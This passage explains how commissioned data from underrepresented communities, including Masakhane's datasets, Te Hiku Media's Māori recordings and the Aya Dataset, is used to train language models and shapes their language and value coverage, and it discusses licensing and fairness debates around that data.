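# Commissioned human-written data from underrepresented communities

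## What commissioned community data is and what it is meant to correct

Commissioned community data is text, answers or judgments that people from a particular community produce on request for training or testing AI models. Some contributors are paid and others volunteer. Most of the text used to train a large language model (a program that learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection) instead comes from web pages whose authors weren't writing for that purpose. The web has little or no text in most of the world's languages.

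Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gather language data. Contributors to the Aya Dataset wrote questions and answers, while contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment chose among chatbot replies. Such projects can help a model handle a language it handles badly, and they can change what the model treats as normal, polite or right. People often confuse these two aims.

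### Where human data enters a model

Developers put human-made data into a model at three points, and a contribution serves a different purpose at each. A question from NormAd, a test set of etiquette scenarios, can illustrate these differences. The question is whether it is acceptable for Emily, a guest at a friend's house in India, to pass the salt using only her left hand. In many Indian settings it isn't, because people there traditionally pass things with the right hand or with both.

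In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. From Hindi web pages it can learn grammar, the word for salt and a lot about food. But it will learn the rule about the left hand only if enough people wrote about it, and people who share a custom seldom need to write it down.

The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instruction data, or pairs of a prompt and a good answer. A contributor might write out the salt question and answer that Emily should have used her right hand, with a line on why. Training then raises the probability that the model gives this answer to that prompt. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, point out that developers have built such sets almost entirely in English. Translating the English sets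 introduces errors and often misses the cultural context. A set that Americans wrote, for example, is unlikely to include a question about Emily's left hand.

Preference tuning usually follows. A contributor reads two or more AI-written responses to the same prompt and picks the best one. Suppose both responses explain the custom correctly, but one advises Emily to apologise and switch hands while the other says guests needn't bother. The contributor's choice records a judgment about manners and deference, so it is value data, meaning data from which a model learns what people approve of, prefer or think right.

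The older way to use such choices is to train a second model to predict them and then adjust the first model to score well by that prediction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

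Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before preference tuning, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. DPO therefore depends on a contrast between the two answers, and if both candidate responses had told Emily that the left hand was fine, choosing between them could not have taught the model otherwise.

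That limit matters in practice. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them during training with 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change in the models' answers came from instruction tuning. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, an AI-written instruction set, moved toward supporting immigration instead, though neither dataset was designed to teach opinions.

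Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the model's stances very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in tone, length or style and took much the same stance. When they generated pairs with opposite stances, DPO shifted the model by 0.53 toward supporting immigration where the chosen answers supported it. The model moved only partway when the chosen answers went against what it had learned in instruction tuning. PPO, a standard algorithm of the older, two-model kind, barely moved the model even with these pairs.

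These models are small, and the strong pairs were synthetic, written by a model. But Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes something similar in full-size products. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on safety tests. The team doesn't extend the finding to other model families, and safety behavior isn't the same as values. Still, a community that wants to influence a model's values probably gets more from writing answers than from rating them, unless the candidate responses express clearly different values.

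*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the usual training data concerns any particular culture by having a model tag 5.6 million items for cultural content, such as festivals, food and social norms. The model tagged 65% of a multilingual web sample used for pretraining, 12% of a large instruction set, 18% of a preference set and under 1% of a set for training step-by-step reasoning. The drop after pretraining is probably smaller than it looks, because the web sample heavily overrepresented small languages. The model also read whole web documents but only the prompts of the later sets, so it had more chances to find cultural content in the web sample.

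Comparisons among the later sets don't have the second problem, and they favor commissioned data. The cultural share was 68% for the prompts that Aya's volunteers wrote from scratch, against 12% for the general instruction set. It was 50% for PRISM, against 18% for a preference set rated by an AI. Adding languages to a dataset widened the range of places it mentioned but did not keep raising the cultural share.

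### The missing text

People speak more than 7,000 languages and write roughly half of them. Far fewer have much machine-readable text online. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from 2013 to April 2024, and found non-English text in 1,868 language-script pairs. Only 474 of those pairs had more than 1,000 documents, and 203 had at least 10,000. In 70% of the pairs, more than half the documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn a fair amount of grammar from these sources, but very little about everyday customs such as how people treat dinner guests.

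A language in this position is usually called low-resource, meaning that it has little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. The shortage has causes that predate AI. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026) counts over 6,000 living languages that mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications don't support. People who can't easily type their language on a phone won't put much of it on the web.

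More crawling is unlikely to fix this, because those counts already include eleven years of crawls. Loosening the filters mostly adds text in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues found that where a small language has a large close relative, text in the relative sometimes made up more than 90% of what software had labelled as the small one.

A community that wrote little online before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 has little web text from that period to recover. Printed books and recordings exist in many of these communities' languages, but someone has to find them and scan or transcribe them.

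Text written since then raises another doubt, because a chatbot may have written some of it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news sentences from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024 to trace the spread of wording associated with AI. The method needs plentiful news text from all four years, so the study covers languages from English to Icelandic and Kyrgyz but excludes nearly all low-resource languages. AI-written web text is a reasonable concern for those languages too, but nobody has yet measured how much there is.

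The remaining option is to ask people to write new text, but the amount they can write limits where this helps. Meta's models of the time were trained on roughly 30 trillion words, according to Rishi Bommasani, a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2025). Writing that much at a thousand words a day would take one person 30 billion days. A small language needs far less, but commissioned text will still not make up a noticeable share of pretraining data. Instruction and preference datasets are far smaller, so a few thousand contributors can make a difference to them.

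### Speaking a language and sharing its speakers' values

A model has language coverage if it can read and write a language competently, and value coverage if its answers reflect what the people it serves approve of, prefer or think right. A community can have one without the other. For example, an Indian who uses a chatbot in English has no language problem but may still find that its default answers fit other people's values.

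The evidence suggests that a model's ability in a language is only partly related to how well it reflects the views of that language's speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models aligned better with local opinion in the languages they handled better, but OpenAI's models showed no such pattern. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested American and Chinese models and found that each group reflected the values of its home country. Changing the language of the prompt generally made no significant difference.

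In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), by contrast, nearly every model gave less culturally appropriate answers, by Arab standards, when asked the same question in English or Chinese instead of Arabic. On a five-point scale, Gemini 3.1 scored 3.92 in Arabic, 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. The two results may be compatible, since broad value dimensions could stay the same while the manners of an answer vary with its language. Either way, working in Arabic helped, which is some reason not to treat language data as irrelevant to values.

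*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of whether models that cover a community's languages also reflect its views. It tests six "regional" models built for Indian languages (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, with 7 to 24 billion parameters) and six global models, including GPT-4o and the base models from which some of the Indian ones were derived.

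Their main measure of opinion uses 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread in each country, scoring similarity from 0 to 1, and then computed

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{\text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US})}{1 - \text{Sim}(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

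The denominator is the largest tilt possible in either direction, given how much the two countries disagree. A score of +1 means fully Indian and −1 fully American. With ordinary English prompts, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda tilted significantly toward the United States, the other three scored near zero, and none tilted significantly toward India. Sarvam-M scored −0.22, further toward the US than Mistral 3.1, the global model it is built on. When asked in Hindi, two models tilted slightly toward India, by 7% and 4%.

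Agarwal and colleagues also placed the models on a map of national values that political scientists derive from ten World Values Survey questions. With default prompts, all six Indian models were farther from India on the map than the United States was.

One Pew question asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% said very good and 17% said very bad, while 63% of Americans said very bad. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which is closer to American opinion but far more uniform. Part of the mismatch is therefore a failure to represent disagreement of any kind. Many people, including Indians, would not want a model to match the survey on this question.

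The results on etiquette, a less contentious subject, are if anything worse. On 29 NormAd questions about India, Mistral 3.1 got 61% right. Sarvam-M, after its developer's further training, got 35%, where guessing would give 33%. On one of these questions, the one about Emily and the salt, Mistral answered correctly that the left hand was not acceptable, and Sarvam-M answered that it was. Airavata and Gajendra also scored close to chance. Their neutral position on the opinion questions is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that can barely tell the answers apart will not lean far toward anyone's views.

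Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the tilt. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra were pretrained mostly on Western text, then trained to follow instructions on a much smaller amount of data, largely machine-translated from English. The explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, since the study did not train a model on native Indian data to see whether the tilt went away. Krutrim-2 does not fit it well, because an Indian company seems to have pretrained that model from scratch and it still leans American.

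The study covers one country and fairly small models, but other papers report similar results. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), human raters judged answers about six countries, and GPT-4o matched or beat the national models on fit with local norms. For Norwegian, it scored a perfect 5.0, compared with 1.8 for a Nordic model. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested small Arabic, Russian and Hindi models against GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and none of the small models came out ahead in its main comparison.

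Size confounds both comparisons, because the national models are often much smaller than their rivals. The Indian study's comparison of Sarvam-M with its own base model avoids that problem, so it is the strongest evidence here. The Arabic model Fanar 2.0 is an exception, scoring 3.86 in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, almost level with Gemini. Regional models can evidently do well on local norms, but training on the local language has not reliably produced that result.

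### Four tests

If translated instructions and more web text don't supply a community's values, people from that community might. Whether they can in practice depends on the four tests below, which conflict with one another. For instance, letting a chatbot draft the text is the cheapest way to get more of it from each contributor, but AI writing help changes what people write.

1. Scale: a project passes if it collects enough to change a model's behavior measurably at the stage where the data enters.
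2. Cost: it passes if someone can afford that amount, counting volunteers' time, in languages that offer no commercial return.
3. Representativeness: it passes if its contributors form a representative sample of the community, matching it on stated traits such as age, sex and education.
4. Human authorship: it passes if the words or choices are the contributors' own, and not AI-assisted contributions that a model wrote, translated, edited or picked for them.

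## Masakhane and Te Hiku Media: language data run by its speakers

Masakhane and Te Hiku Media both put a language's speakers in charge of making its data, but they disagree about who should be able to use it. Masakhane's members publish their datasets for anyone to use. Te Hiku Media, which broadcasts in te reo Māori (the Māori language) from the far north of New Zealand, keeps its recordings and decides who may build on them. Most of this material is language data, which helps a model transcribe, translate or pick out names. AfriHate, a dataset by researchers from Masakhane's network, is value data because it records native speakers' judgments about which posts in their languages were hateful.

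### How Masakhane works

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning school for African researchers. Its first paper, *Masakhane* (2020), set out three goals: to build a community of African language researchers, to make datasets and tools for them, and to find ways of working that other scattered research communities could copy.

In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues blame the poor state of software for African languages on having too few people working on them as much as on a lack of text. In 2018, five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations listed by authors at the field's five main conferences were African.

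The paper describes the roles that machine translation needs. Content creators write, translators translate, and curators choose the texts and check that each sentence is paired with the correct translation. Language technologists train the model, evaluators judge its output, and stakeholders use it. English and French have plenty of people in every role, and each group's work gives the others material to work with. Luo, with over 4 million speakers, had no Wikipedia articles in May 2020, so translators had little to start from. Curators of small-language datasets are often outsiders, and someone who can't read Igbo won't notice when the software pairs the wrong sentences.

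Masakhane's remedy was to admit anyone and let people change roles. Someone might join because they want school material in their own language, use the group's tutorials to learn how to train a model, and later tell writers what text the model still needs. Members work online, hold weekly video meetings, and vote on the public agendas. Several researchers from outside Africa have acted as mentors. Within about a year, the group had grown to more than 400 people from at least 20 countries. Most of the 37 who answered an early survey were undergraduates, not all of them in computer science.

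A dataset usually starts with something a member wants. A Namibian participant who hoped to preserve Damara culture held sessions with other speakers to collect and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. Nigerian members translated their own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist reach parliamentary records that were public in principle but accessible only through internal tools.

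The member then sets some sentences aside as a test and trains a model on the rest, following a tutorial that runs on Google's online computing service. The member submits the model, its settings and its scores to Masakhane's public code repository under their own name, so later users know whom to ask. Thirty-three participants produced 46 benchmarks this way, each consisting of a trained model and its score on a fixed test. The benchmarks include translation from English into 39 African languages. Most of the training text was religious and came from JW300, a collection originally meant for missionary work.

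Speakers who evaluated the models quickly exposed a weakness in those benchmarks. Within ten days, eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages, mostly of sentences from TED talks and a COVID-19 survey. Nekoto and colleagues compared the models' output with the corrected versions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely two translations match in wording. The Nigerian Pidgin model, which had scored 23 on religious text, scored 3 on the survey. Scores fell on at least one of the new texts in six of the nine languages, even though comparing a model's output with a corrected version of that output should inflate its score.

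The Yoruba model's score instead rose from 39 on religious text to 86 on the survey, while the Igbo model's fell from 35 to 12 with almost the same amount of training data. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's dialects, because the training text mixes them and the evaluator had to choose between them. The Yoruba evaluator may simply have corrected less. Only Hausa had two evaluators for the same text, and their judgments of individual sentences correlated at a modest 0.56.

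### MasakhaNER: labelling names

Masakhane's members soon moved beyond translation. In *MasakhaNER*, Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021) built a dataset for named entity recognition, the task of marking names in a text. Search engines, spell-checkers and voice assistants rely on this task. The dataset covers ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba.

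The labellers marked people, places, organisations and dates in about 26,700 sentences from local news. In "The Emir of Kano turbaned Zhang who has spent 18 years in Nigeria", for example, Zhang is a person, Kano and Nigeria are places, and "18 years" counts as a date. The sentence is harder to label in some of the other languages. "Nigeria" has six spellings across the ten languages, and the Amharic script has no capital letters to mark names.

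Each language had two to six labellers, all native speakers from the region where the news came from. They received no pay, but each is an author of the paper.

The annotators' agreement scores were between 0.96 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scores were this high partly because the annotators met in workshops to settle their differences. In the four languages with perfect scores, two people labelled each word and were told to resolve any conflict between themselves. The scores therefore measure the consistency of the finished labels, and people labelling independently would probably have agreed less. That matters little for labelling names, where there is usually a right answer, but settling differences this way would be a mistake in a dataset about what people find offensive.

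The labels greatly improved the models of the time. Adelani and colleagues tested XLM-R, a model that Facebook had pretrained on 100 languages, on six of the African languages. After training on 14,000 labelled English sentences, it averaged 37 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed names and false alarms. After training on each language's own data instead, usually about 2,000 sentences, it averaged 77. In Wolof, the score rose from 24 to 70.

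Data in a neighbouring language also helped. A model trained only on names labelled in Hausa averaged 53 on the same six languages, well above the English result, with about a seventh as much training data. A handful of volunteers can therefore produce enough data for a narrow task like this.

XLM-R is now a small, old model, and current models need far fewer labelled examples to learn the task. The dataset has remained more useful as a test than as training data. *AfroBench* (2023) used it to check how well large language models handle African languages, and *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) followed it with a second collection.

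### AfriHate: judging what is hateful

The word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria, but in the south it can be an insult. A keyword filter can't tell the two uses apart, and neither can a moderator who doesn't know the region. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of 15 African languages to label Twitter posts as hateful, abusive or neutral, and to mark the target of each hateful post, such as ethnicity, politics, gender or religion. The project commissioned these labels, but the posts themselves already existed.

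Finding hateful posts also took local knowledge. Native speakers supplied keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers to submit more through an anonymous form. But most of the Hausa posts in a pilot round were neutral, partly because of words like "aboki", so for Hausa and several other languages the team had labellers first pick out posts that looked hateful or abusive.

The large crowdwork platforms had too few speakers of these languages, so the team recruited and trained its own labellers, with a native speaker in charge of quality for each language. It paid them more than the minimum wage and let them quit at any time, because reading abuse is distressing. The funding came from Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre set up.

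Three or four people normally judged each post, and the majority's label became the final one. Muhammad and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats all labels as equally likely by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases in which two labellers chose the same label, and $k$ is the number of labels, which is three. The scores ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. By this formula, two Tigrinya labellers agreed on about 64% of posts and two isiZulu labellers on about 87%. The high scores are less impressive because in those languages someone had already selected posts that seemed abusive.

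Low agreement between labellers isn't necessarily a flaw in data about values. About three quarters of the hateful Tigrinya posts attacked people for their politics, and the collection covers 2012 to 2023, which includes the war in Tigray. People on different sides of a war may honestly disagree about what is hateful. A majority vote hides this disagreement, but the team also published each labeller's choices, so others can train on it.

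The number of labellers is a more serious limit. Seven of the 15 languages, including Hausa with some 63 million speakers, had only three labellers each. Three well-trained people can tell a developer a lot about Hausa insults that an outsider would miss, but they can't establish where Hausa speakers as a whole draw the line between harsh and hateful speech. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers don't cover every view.

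The team used these judgments to train a small model that had already been pretrained on African languages, and it reached an average F1 of 78. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored about 62 with instructions alone and about 71 when the prompt included 20 examples. The gap was much wider in Hausa, where the trained model scored 82 and GPT-4o scored 58. But the Yoruba data contained only 150 hateful posts, and on that category the trained model scored 12 while GPT-4o scored 53. Newer general models have probably narrowed the trained model's lead elsewhere.

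Muhammad and colleagues say that no one should use models built on AfriHate to remove posts automatically. Other researchers have reused the data for testing, as in *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), which adapts a language model to African social media. A label of "hateful" does not supply a polite alternative, so using the data to change how a chatbot speaks would take another step. A developer could filter the chatbot's answers with a model trained on the labels, or ask the labellers to write and choose better answers.

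### Grants and 9,000 hours of speech

This labelled text does little to reduce the shortage. According to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language, and the archive recognises just 28 of the continent's languages. Volunteers working in their spare time were unlikely to close that gap, and Masakhane now has a funded organisation, the Masakhane African Languages Hub in Kenya, alongside its volunteer network.

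In January 2026, the Hub invited grant proposals for datasets in 50 languages. TechAfrica News (2026) lists the backers as Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian governments' development bodies. Later that year, the Hub launched LINGUA Africa with Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation. The programme offered each project up to $250,000 in cash and, as iAfrica reported, up to $400,000 in computing credits.

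The Hub received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, and chose 26, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Some grantees will build datasets, others models or tools, and others applications in areas such as health and farming. Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026) includes dialects and sign languages in its count of languages.

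The largest recent collection is African Next Voices, which recorded 9,000 hours of spoken conversation in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and made them free for developers to use (Semafor, *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa*, 2025). The subjects include farming, health and education. The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*, and Meta also contributed, according to Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), who work on the project. Vukosi Marivate is also an author of Masakhane's first paper and of *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025), which presents the South African recordings.

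Recording makes sense for languages that people speak far more than they write. Contributors would also find it harder to use a chatbot's answers in a live conversation than to paste them into a written task.

*Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes the project's Bambara recordings from Mali, which total 612 hours from 512 speakers in the capital, Bamako, and four other places in the south. The researchers cleaned these down to about 423 hours and published both versions. They kept the range of accents narrow and avoided speech that switches between languages, since uniform recordings make it easier to train a first model. They acknowledge that a representative set would include a wider range of accents and speech that switches between languages. Software trained on the recordings may therefore work better for Bambara speakers from Bamako than for those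 from other regions.

Total hours can also mislead when most of the recordings lack transcripts, because speech recognisers learn mainly from transcribed speech. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces over 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages, which Google gathered over three years with African organisations such as Makerere University. Only about 1,250 of those hours have transcripts.

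### How Te Hiku Media gathered its recordings

Te Hiku Media started much earlier and with a different purpose. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, explains that it dates from 1990, belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of the far north, and has language revival at the centre of its work. Over more than 30 years it built up about 1,000 hours of digitised recordings of Māori speakers. Few people could search them, because transcribing by hand is slow and needs someone fluent. Te Hiku wanted a speech recogniser to transcribe them, which required recordings with matching text.

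Te Hiku first explained the plan to elders and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. In NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku says the station began with elders because it most wanted to transcribe their speech. But there weren't enough elders, and the recogniser also had to work for children, middle-aged speakers and people who had learned Māori as a second language.

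In 2018 Te Hiku therefore ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"). In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which came to more than 300 hours of speech. Because the readers were given the phrases, each recording already had a transcript.

*Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes how Te Hiku used these recordings to build the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori and began transcribing its archive. The recogniser correctly transcribes 92% of Māori speech and 82% of speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). Te Hiku then developed a transcription website, a synthetic Māori voice and Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation.

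The New Zealand government now funds a seven-year successor, Papa Reo. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* says the project aims to create a platform that other small Indigenous communities can use to build their own speech tools.

### Why Te Hiku kept the data

A labelled collection of Māori speech was valuable to technology companies, and the community had to take steps to stop them from getting it. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) sets out the community's reasoning. A company with no connection to Māori would shape the language through its products, for instance by deciding how a voice assistant pronounces a place name for thousands of learners. Māori people gave the recordings and know the language best, so they should build the technology and be its main beneficiaries.

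The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes the view that information about a family or tribe belongs to all its members, and that individual ownership of data is a European idea. If so, one speaker's consent can't sign away the group's interest in the data. Someone has to look after that interest over time, and Te Hiku's licence is an attempt to put this duty in writing.

The same question has come up with a text-to-speech model built outside Te Hiku. *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* reports that the model's developer, a university researcher named Keegan, decided not to release it publicly. He is instead discussing guardianship with the three iwi of Katipa, the speaker whose voice the model uses. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing so that the model could run in the meantime.

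### Two licences

Kaitiakitanga means guardianship, and a kaitiaki is a guardian. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* is built on this idea and comes in several versions for different products. Te Hiku Media describes it as a living licence that will change as needed.

- **Guardianship.** When someone records their voice in the Rongo app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the recording. With Kaituhi, the transcription service, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian. The Spinoff adds that contributors to Te Hiku's archive keep ownership of what they gave.
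- **Permitted use.** Te Hiku may use Rongo recordings to improve its services, including its pronunciation and speech recognition models. The use must fit tikanga (Māori custom) and the work of reviving, preserving and promoting the language.
- **Sharing.** A guardian using Kaituhi may share data inside its own organisation, or offer it to improve Papa Reo, if the tikanga attached to that data allows it.
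- **Forbidden use.** No one may use the tools for discrimination or surveillance.
- **Partners.** Outside organisations that work with Te Hiku do so under the licence. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that every product must also have a positive impact for Māori.

Much of this depends on judgment. A court could probably decide whether a police force had used the tools for surveillance, but whether a use fits tikanga is a question for people who know the custom. The licence works because a trusted institution can answer that question.

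The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) is meant for African datasets that their makers want to share. In *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, Koros and Ogonjo (2025) object that standard open licences such as Creative Commons treat all users alike. Under such a licence, a student in Kisumu and a company in California get the same rights to a Luo dataset, though the company can earn far more from it and has less reason to give anything back.

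NOODL instead has tiered terms that depend on where the user is. Users in Africa and other developing countries get lighter terms, while those in richer countries take on more obligations, which are meant to return some of the benefit to the community. Maseno University in Kenya applied the licence to datasets in Dholuo, also called Luo, in 2025, according to the *NOODL* project page from CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre that helped draft the licence.

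*NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026) treats the licence as an early experiment with both promise and limits. Location is an imperfect stand-in for wealth, since a multinational may have an office in Nairobi. Every new licence also makes datasets harder to combine, because a model-builder must satisfy the terms of all of them at once. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) found this problem among existing collections for low-resource African languages. It may hurt a small African team without a lawyer more than it hurts a large company.

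Both licences are hard to enforce against a developer that ignores them. Companies rarely publish a full list of their training data, and outsiders can seldom tell from a finished model whether it was trained on a particular recording. In practice, Te Hiku's strongest protection is that only it has the files. A dataset under NOODL can be downloaded, so its makers rely much more on users' honesty.

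### Withholding data or giving it away

Masakhane's datasets have many users because they are open. Researchers test language models on MasakhaNER and AfriHate, and developers need such tests to find and fix weaknesses in languages like Hausa. Open speech data also reaches large models fairly directly. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's paper on a speech recogniser for over 1,600 languages, lists African Next Voices among the partner projects that Meta funded to create such data. The effect on chatbots is much harder to trace, because few developers disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether a labelled African dataset made a difference.

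Standard open licences generally require nothing more than credit. Meta chose to help fund African Next Voices, but any competitor may now use the recordings without paying.

Te Hiku's choice also has disadvantages for Māori speakers. Many will use chatbots and voice assistants from large companies regardless of what Te Hiku does, and those products will be trained on whatever Māori the web offers. OpenAI, for example, lists Māori among the languages of its speech recogniser, Whisper. Te Hiku evaluated Whisper and, as *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* records, called the result a case study in colonisation. The complaint may be fair, but refusal can't stop a company from producing a Māori model without a Māori institution's consent, and that model will lack the elders' recordings that might have improved it.

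One argument for withholding the archive is that Te Hiku can still license it later on better terms, whereas nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. The value of keeping that option depends on how badly developers need the data. Te Hiku's bargaining power will shrink if developers learn to cover a language from a few hours of speech, as the range of languages in Meta's recogniser suggests they might.

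The better choice probably depends on the material. Labels marking names in published news stories reveal little about anyone and become more valuable with each new user, so the case for releasing them is strong. The case is weaker for recordings of an elder's voice, which others could clone or use to sell things.

### Whether participation hides extraction

Some critics doubt that inviting communities to take part makes AI fairer. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation points to people's involvement to make an unequal arrangement look fair. They argue that AI already depends on a huge amount of participation, from workers who label images to web users who identify traffic lights to prove they are human. Most of these people had no say in the product, and many received nothing.

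"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply labour that improves a system. In participation as consultation, designers ask for opinions during a short project and may then ignore them. In participation as justice, the community shares control and benefits in a long partnership.

Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this last kind, because a software business profits by spreading one product to new places at little extra cost, while a real partnership takes time and money in each place. They recommend treating participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying them. They also recommend consultation that fits its setting and partnerships that last.

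Birhane and colleagues raise a similar worry about Masakhane. They praise its openness and the power it gives participants, but point out that companies could use the free datasets to improve their products and return nothing to the people who did the work. The companies might even come to be seen as the authorities on African languages. They compare this to British colonial rule, which governed through local chiefs and so gave foreign control an appearance of consent. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't document a case of it. Six of its seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and the seventh wrote it as a DeepMind intern.

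Masakhane's members can answer part of the charge. Nekoto and colleagues place crowdsourcing, where people only supply data, at the lowest level of participation. They wanted members to choose the questions and analyse the results too, and members largely did. Members picked the languages that the benchmarks cover, and the volunteers who labelled MasakhaNER were credited as authors on the paper. Authorship is a reward for a student who hopes for a research career, but it would mean much less to a farmer or a market trader. AfriHate's labellers received wages, which is closer to what Sloane and colleagues recommend.

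Companies that benefit from open data without giving anything back are a harder problem. *It's the NOODL License* (2025) traces the licence to African researchers' own experience of unfair terms under standard open licensing, so the licence is partly that research community's response.

Grants from Google.org and Microsoft now help pay for African-language data, which is a return of sorts, and an African-led Hub chooses the projects. The early members voted on what to work on, while today's applicants must fit categories agreed with funders, some of which belong to companies that could use the results. This doesn't make the work extractive, but members' votes decide less of the agenda than they did in 2020.

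Te Hiku gives the most complete answer to the charge, and Birhane and colleagues single it out for allowing refusal. Contributors know what their recordings are for, and an institution belonging to their tribes can turn a buyer away. But few communities could copy it soon. Te Hiku had a radio station, three decades of recordings and the trust of its elders before it trained any model, and it now has seven years of government funding. A group of Dendi or Fon speakers with none of these can still refuse to share its data, but would have trouble building a speech recogniser.

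## The Aya Dataset: volunteers write instructions in 65 languages

Communities without an institution like Te Hiku Media can contribute to someone else's project, and in 2023 the largest such project for instruction data was Aya. Anyone fluent in a language could visit its website and write questions and answers for training a chatbot. Cohere For AI, the non-profit research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, organised it. The idea came from the lab's open community of volunteer researchers, who started work in January 2023, according to Cohere For AI's *Aya at a glance*.

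The Aya Dataset contains 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Bhatia and colleagues found that instruction data can shift a model's stances considerably, so a dataset like this could carry a community's values as well as its language. But in many languages a few people wrote most of the text, and Cohere mixed the dataset with far more machine-translated data.

### From sign-up to published pair

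At first, contributors needed an account with Discord, a chat service. When the organisers found that people in some countries hardly use it, they allowed Google accounts too, which brought in users from several new countries. Almost half of contributors used the site on a phone. The organisers asked contributors for their country, age range, gender, languages and dialects in a short form.

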